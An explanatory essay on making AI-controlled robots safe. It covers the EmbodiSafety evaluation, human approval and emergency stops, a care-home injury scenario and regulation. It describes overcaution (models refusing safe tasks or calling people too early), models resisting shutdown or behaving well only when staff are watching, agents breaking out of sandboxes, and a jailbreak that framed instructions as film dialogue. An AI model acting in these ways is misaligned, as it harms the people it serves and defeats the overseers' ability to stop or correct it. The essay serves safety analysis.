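Developers try to prevent misalignment through training. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues want developers to give robot models explicit written rules and train them on examples of safe and unsafe actions. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that they think chatbot training is not enough because a robot has to judge its surroundings. For example, a robot asked to pour hot water has to check whether a mug or someone's hand is underneath.

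Training can fail when someone words a request cleverly. In one case the Penn group cites, researchers presented their instructions as film dialogue and got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device. This was misuse by a person rather than misalignment, but it shows that rules learned in training may not hold in situations the developers didn't expect.

Evaluation is supposed to find such weaknesses before a model is in use. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models an instruction with either a single image or a sequence of images from a robot's task. The model had to decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. With a sequence, it could also try to recover from a mistake or call a person. A decision counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the risk and proposed a workable next step.

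The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was fully correct in 56.1% of the single-image cases and 61.5% of the sequences. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went ahead without a necessary safeguard in fewer than 5% of cases. It was too cautious much more often, and did something else in 49% of the single-image cases where it could safely have gone ahead.

Extra safety training made two small models better overall but overcautious. The share of harmful requests in the sequences that one model went ahead with fell from 78.5% to zero. But the share of safe cases in which it failed to go ahead rose from 10.5% to 72%, and both models handed recoverable problems to people too early. If a safety feature called a nurse every few minutes, a care home might soon switch it off.

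These results cover judgement in artificial scenes, since the images came from generated videos and no robot moved. They also cannot rule out that a model behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, so developers also limit what a model can do in use. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish between a person who can interrupt a system and one who must approve an action before the system takes it. They recommend approval for decisions with serious consequences, and full automation where people are too slow, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds.

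Sharma and Pursiainen also discuss limits that the AI cannot override and conventional safety equipment placed around an AI-controlled machine. Such limits have to be outside the model's reach, unlike the sandboxes of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### One injury with three causes

Suppose a wheeled robot helps residents of a care home out of bed. One morning it grips a man's forearm too hard and breaks it. There are three possible explanations:

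- *A sensor fault.* The force sensor in the robot's wrist has drifted and reads half the true value, so the robot keeps squeezing.
- *A hijacker.* Someone has got in through the maker's maintenance login and ordered the robot to tighten its grip.
- *A misaligned model.* The developers rewarded the model for getting residents up on time, and it learned to hold on when they pull away. Every part works, and nobody has broken in.

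The man's injury is the same in each case, but the safeguards work differently.

| Safeguard | Sensor fault | Hijacker | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second force sensor that stops the robot if the two disagree | Prevents the injury | No effect, as both sensors agree | No effect, as both sensors agree |
| Motor that is physically too weak to break an arm | Prevents the fracture | Prevents the fracture | Prevents the fracture, but the robot may still hold him against his will |
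| Signed updates and a locked maintenance login | No effect | Closes this way in | No effect: the model came in a genuine update |
| Tests of the model before use | No effect | No effect | May reveal the problem, if some test residents pull away |
| Emergency stop | May limit the injury | May limit the injury, but the hijacker still has access | May limit the injury, but the model is unchanged |

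The weak motor is the only measure in the table that would prevent the fracture no matter why the robot squeezes. Its drawback is that a robot that lifts adults needs a good deal of strength somewhere.

Engineers designed the emergency stop for cases like the sensor fault. A nurse sees the robot doing something wrong and presses the button, a technician replaces the sensor, and the robot goes back to work. The button would also stop a robot whose model was misaligned, as long as it cuts the power directly instead of sending a request through software. But several assumptions behind the button's design might no longer hold.

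A misaligned model could harm a resident without making any violent movement for the nurse to react to, for instance by leaving scalding tea beside a confused man because that is the quickest way to finish the breakfast round. Stopping the robot might also be dangerous if it were holding someone in the air.

Repair is also harder, because the technician would find no broken part and might return the robot to service with the same model. If the maker had installed that model in robots at 5,000 other care homes, pressing one robot's stop button would leave the others running. The hijacked robot, by contrast, would be safe to use again once the maker had shut the intruder out and reinstalled clean software.

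A more capable model might also learn that being stopped keeps it from finishing its task. It could then avoid being stopped without disabling the button, for example by behaving well whenever staff were in the room. Researchers have seen language models in control of a physical robot resist shutdown, sometimes after being told to allow it. There is no evidence that a robot in ordinary use has schemed to keep people away from its emergency stop, so the risk is a reason to keep the button and add other safeguards.

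Causes can also combine. Sharma and Pursiainen describe "mixed" vulnerabilities, in which outside pressure exploits a weakness inside the machine. For example, a hijacker who knew that the wrist sensor reads low could use that error to get past the force limit. After an injury, the care home would therefore need records of the sensor readings, the commands and the model's decisions, stored where neither an intruder nor the model could alter them.

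### Whether effort goes to the wrong place

Some people complain that attention to AI takeover draws effort away from protecting people from ordinary dangerous machines. Mines and other explosives left by wars kill or injure thousands of people a year, while nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Fences, training and mine clearance would help people now, and engineers already know how to provide them.

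People who worry about takeover can reply that a small chance of billions of deaths may deserve more effort than a certain but much smaller harm. They can also deny that the two causes compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, not how governments spend money or diplomats spend their time.

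The complaint is more convincing as a point about how people write rules. For example, promises about nuclear launches that mention only AI leave a gap that more general wording would close.

Other critics think that robot safety rules prevent collisions but leave the model's decisions unexamined. A robot can stay within every limit on force and speed while handing a toddler a bottle of bleach. EU law may widen this gap. Under a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system does not perform a safety function if its maker intends it only for purposes such as automation or convenience. A model that plans a household robot's chores might fit that description, though a court could disagree.

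Defenders of the existing rules can answer that limits on force work even when nobody understands the model, which is a considerable advantage. The rules also deal with the accidents that robots have mostly caused so far. And nobody has an accepted way to certify the decisions of a trained model to the standard that engineers expect of safety equipment. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

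$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per million hours, testers would need about three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to log those hours, and the test conditions would have to match real use. An update to the model could change its behaviour, and then the testers might have to start again.

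This reply explains the gap but doesn't close it. The critics seem right that somebody should test a robot's decisions as well as its movements, and the EU's requirements for 2028 may eventually make this compulsory for some machines. The force limits would still be necessary, because the best models in the tests by Cui and colleagues made far too many mistakes to be the only protection.

### Measures that help whatever the cause

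Some safeguards can be adopted without first settling the argument about causes. Requiring a person to authorise every nuclear launch, as the United States promised to do in 2022, protects against a faulty program, an intruder and a misaligned AI, but only if the person has enough time and a second source of information.

Governments and makers can also limit how many machines one command can reach. Suppose a company has a million robots and sends each update to 1,000 of them on the first day, then raises the total to 10,000 on the second, 100,000 on the third and a million on the fourth. If an update made robots dangerous immediately and the company halted it within a day, it would affect 1,000 robots instead of a million. This reduces the number of machines in the rough formula for total harm, whether the bad update came from a careless engineer, a thief with the signing key or an AI system.

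Gradual release would not stop an attacker who wrote an update that did nothing for a week, because every robot would have it by then. It also delays urgent repairs, so some robots would keep a known flaw for three extra days. A company could release urgent repairs faster once two people in separate departments had approved them, but an attacker would then try to make a malicious update look urgent.

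Large buyers can reduce the danger further by using robots from several makers, so that one flaw or one stolen key does not affect every robot. This costs more in training and spare parts, and it works only if the makers don't share important components. Robots with different bodies may still run the same AI model, for example.
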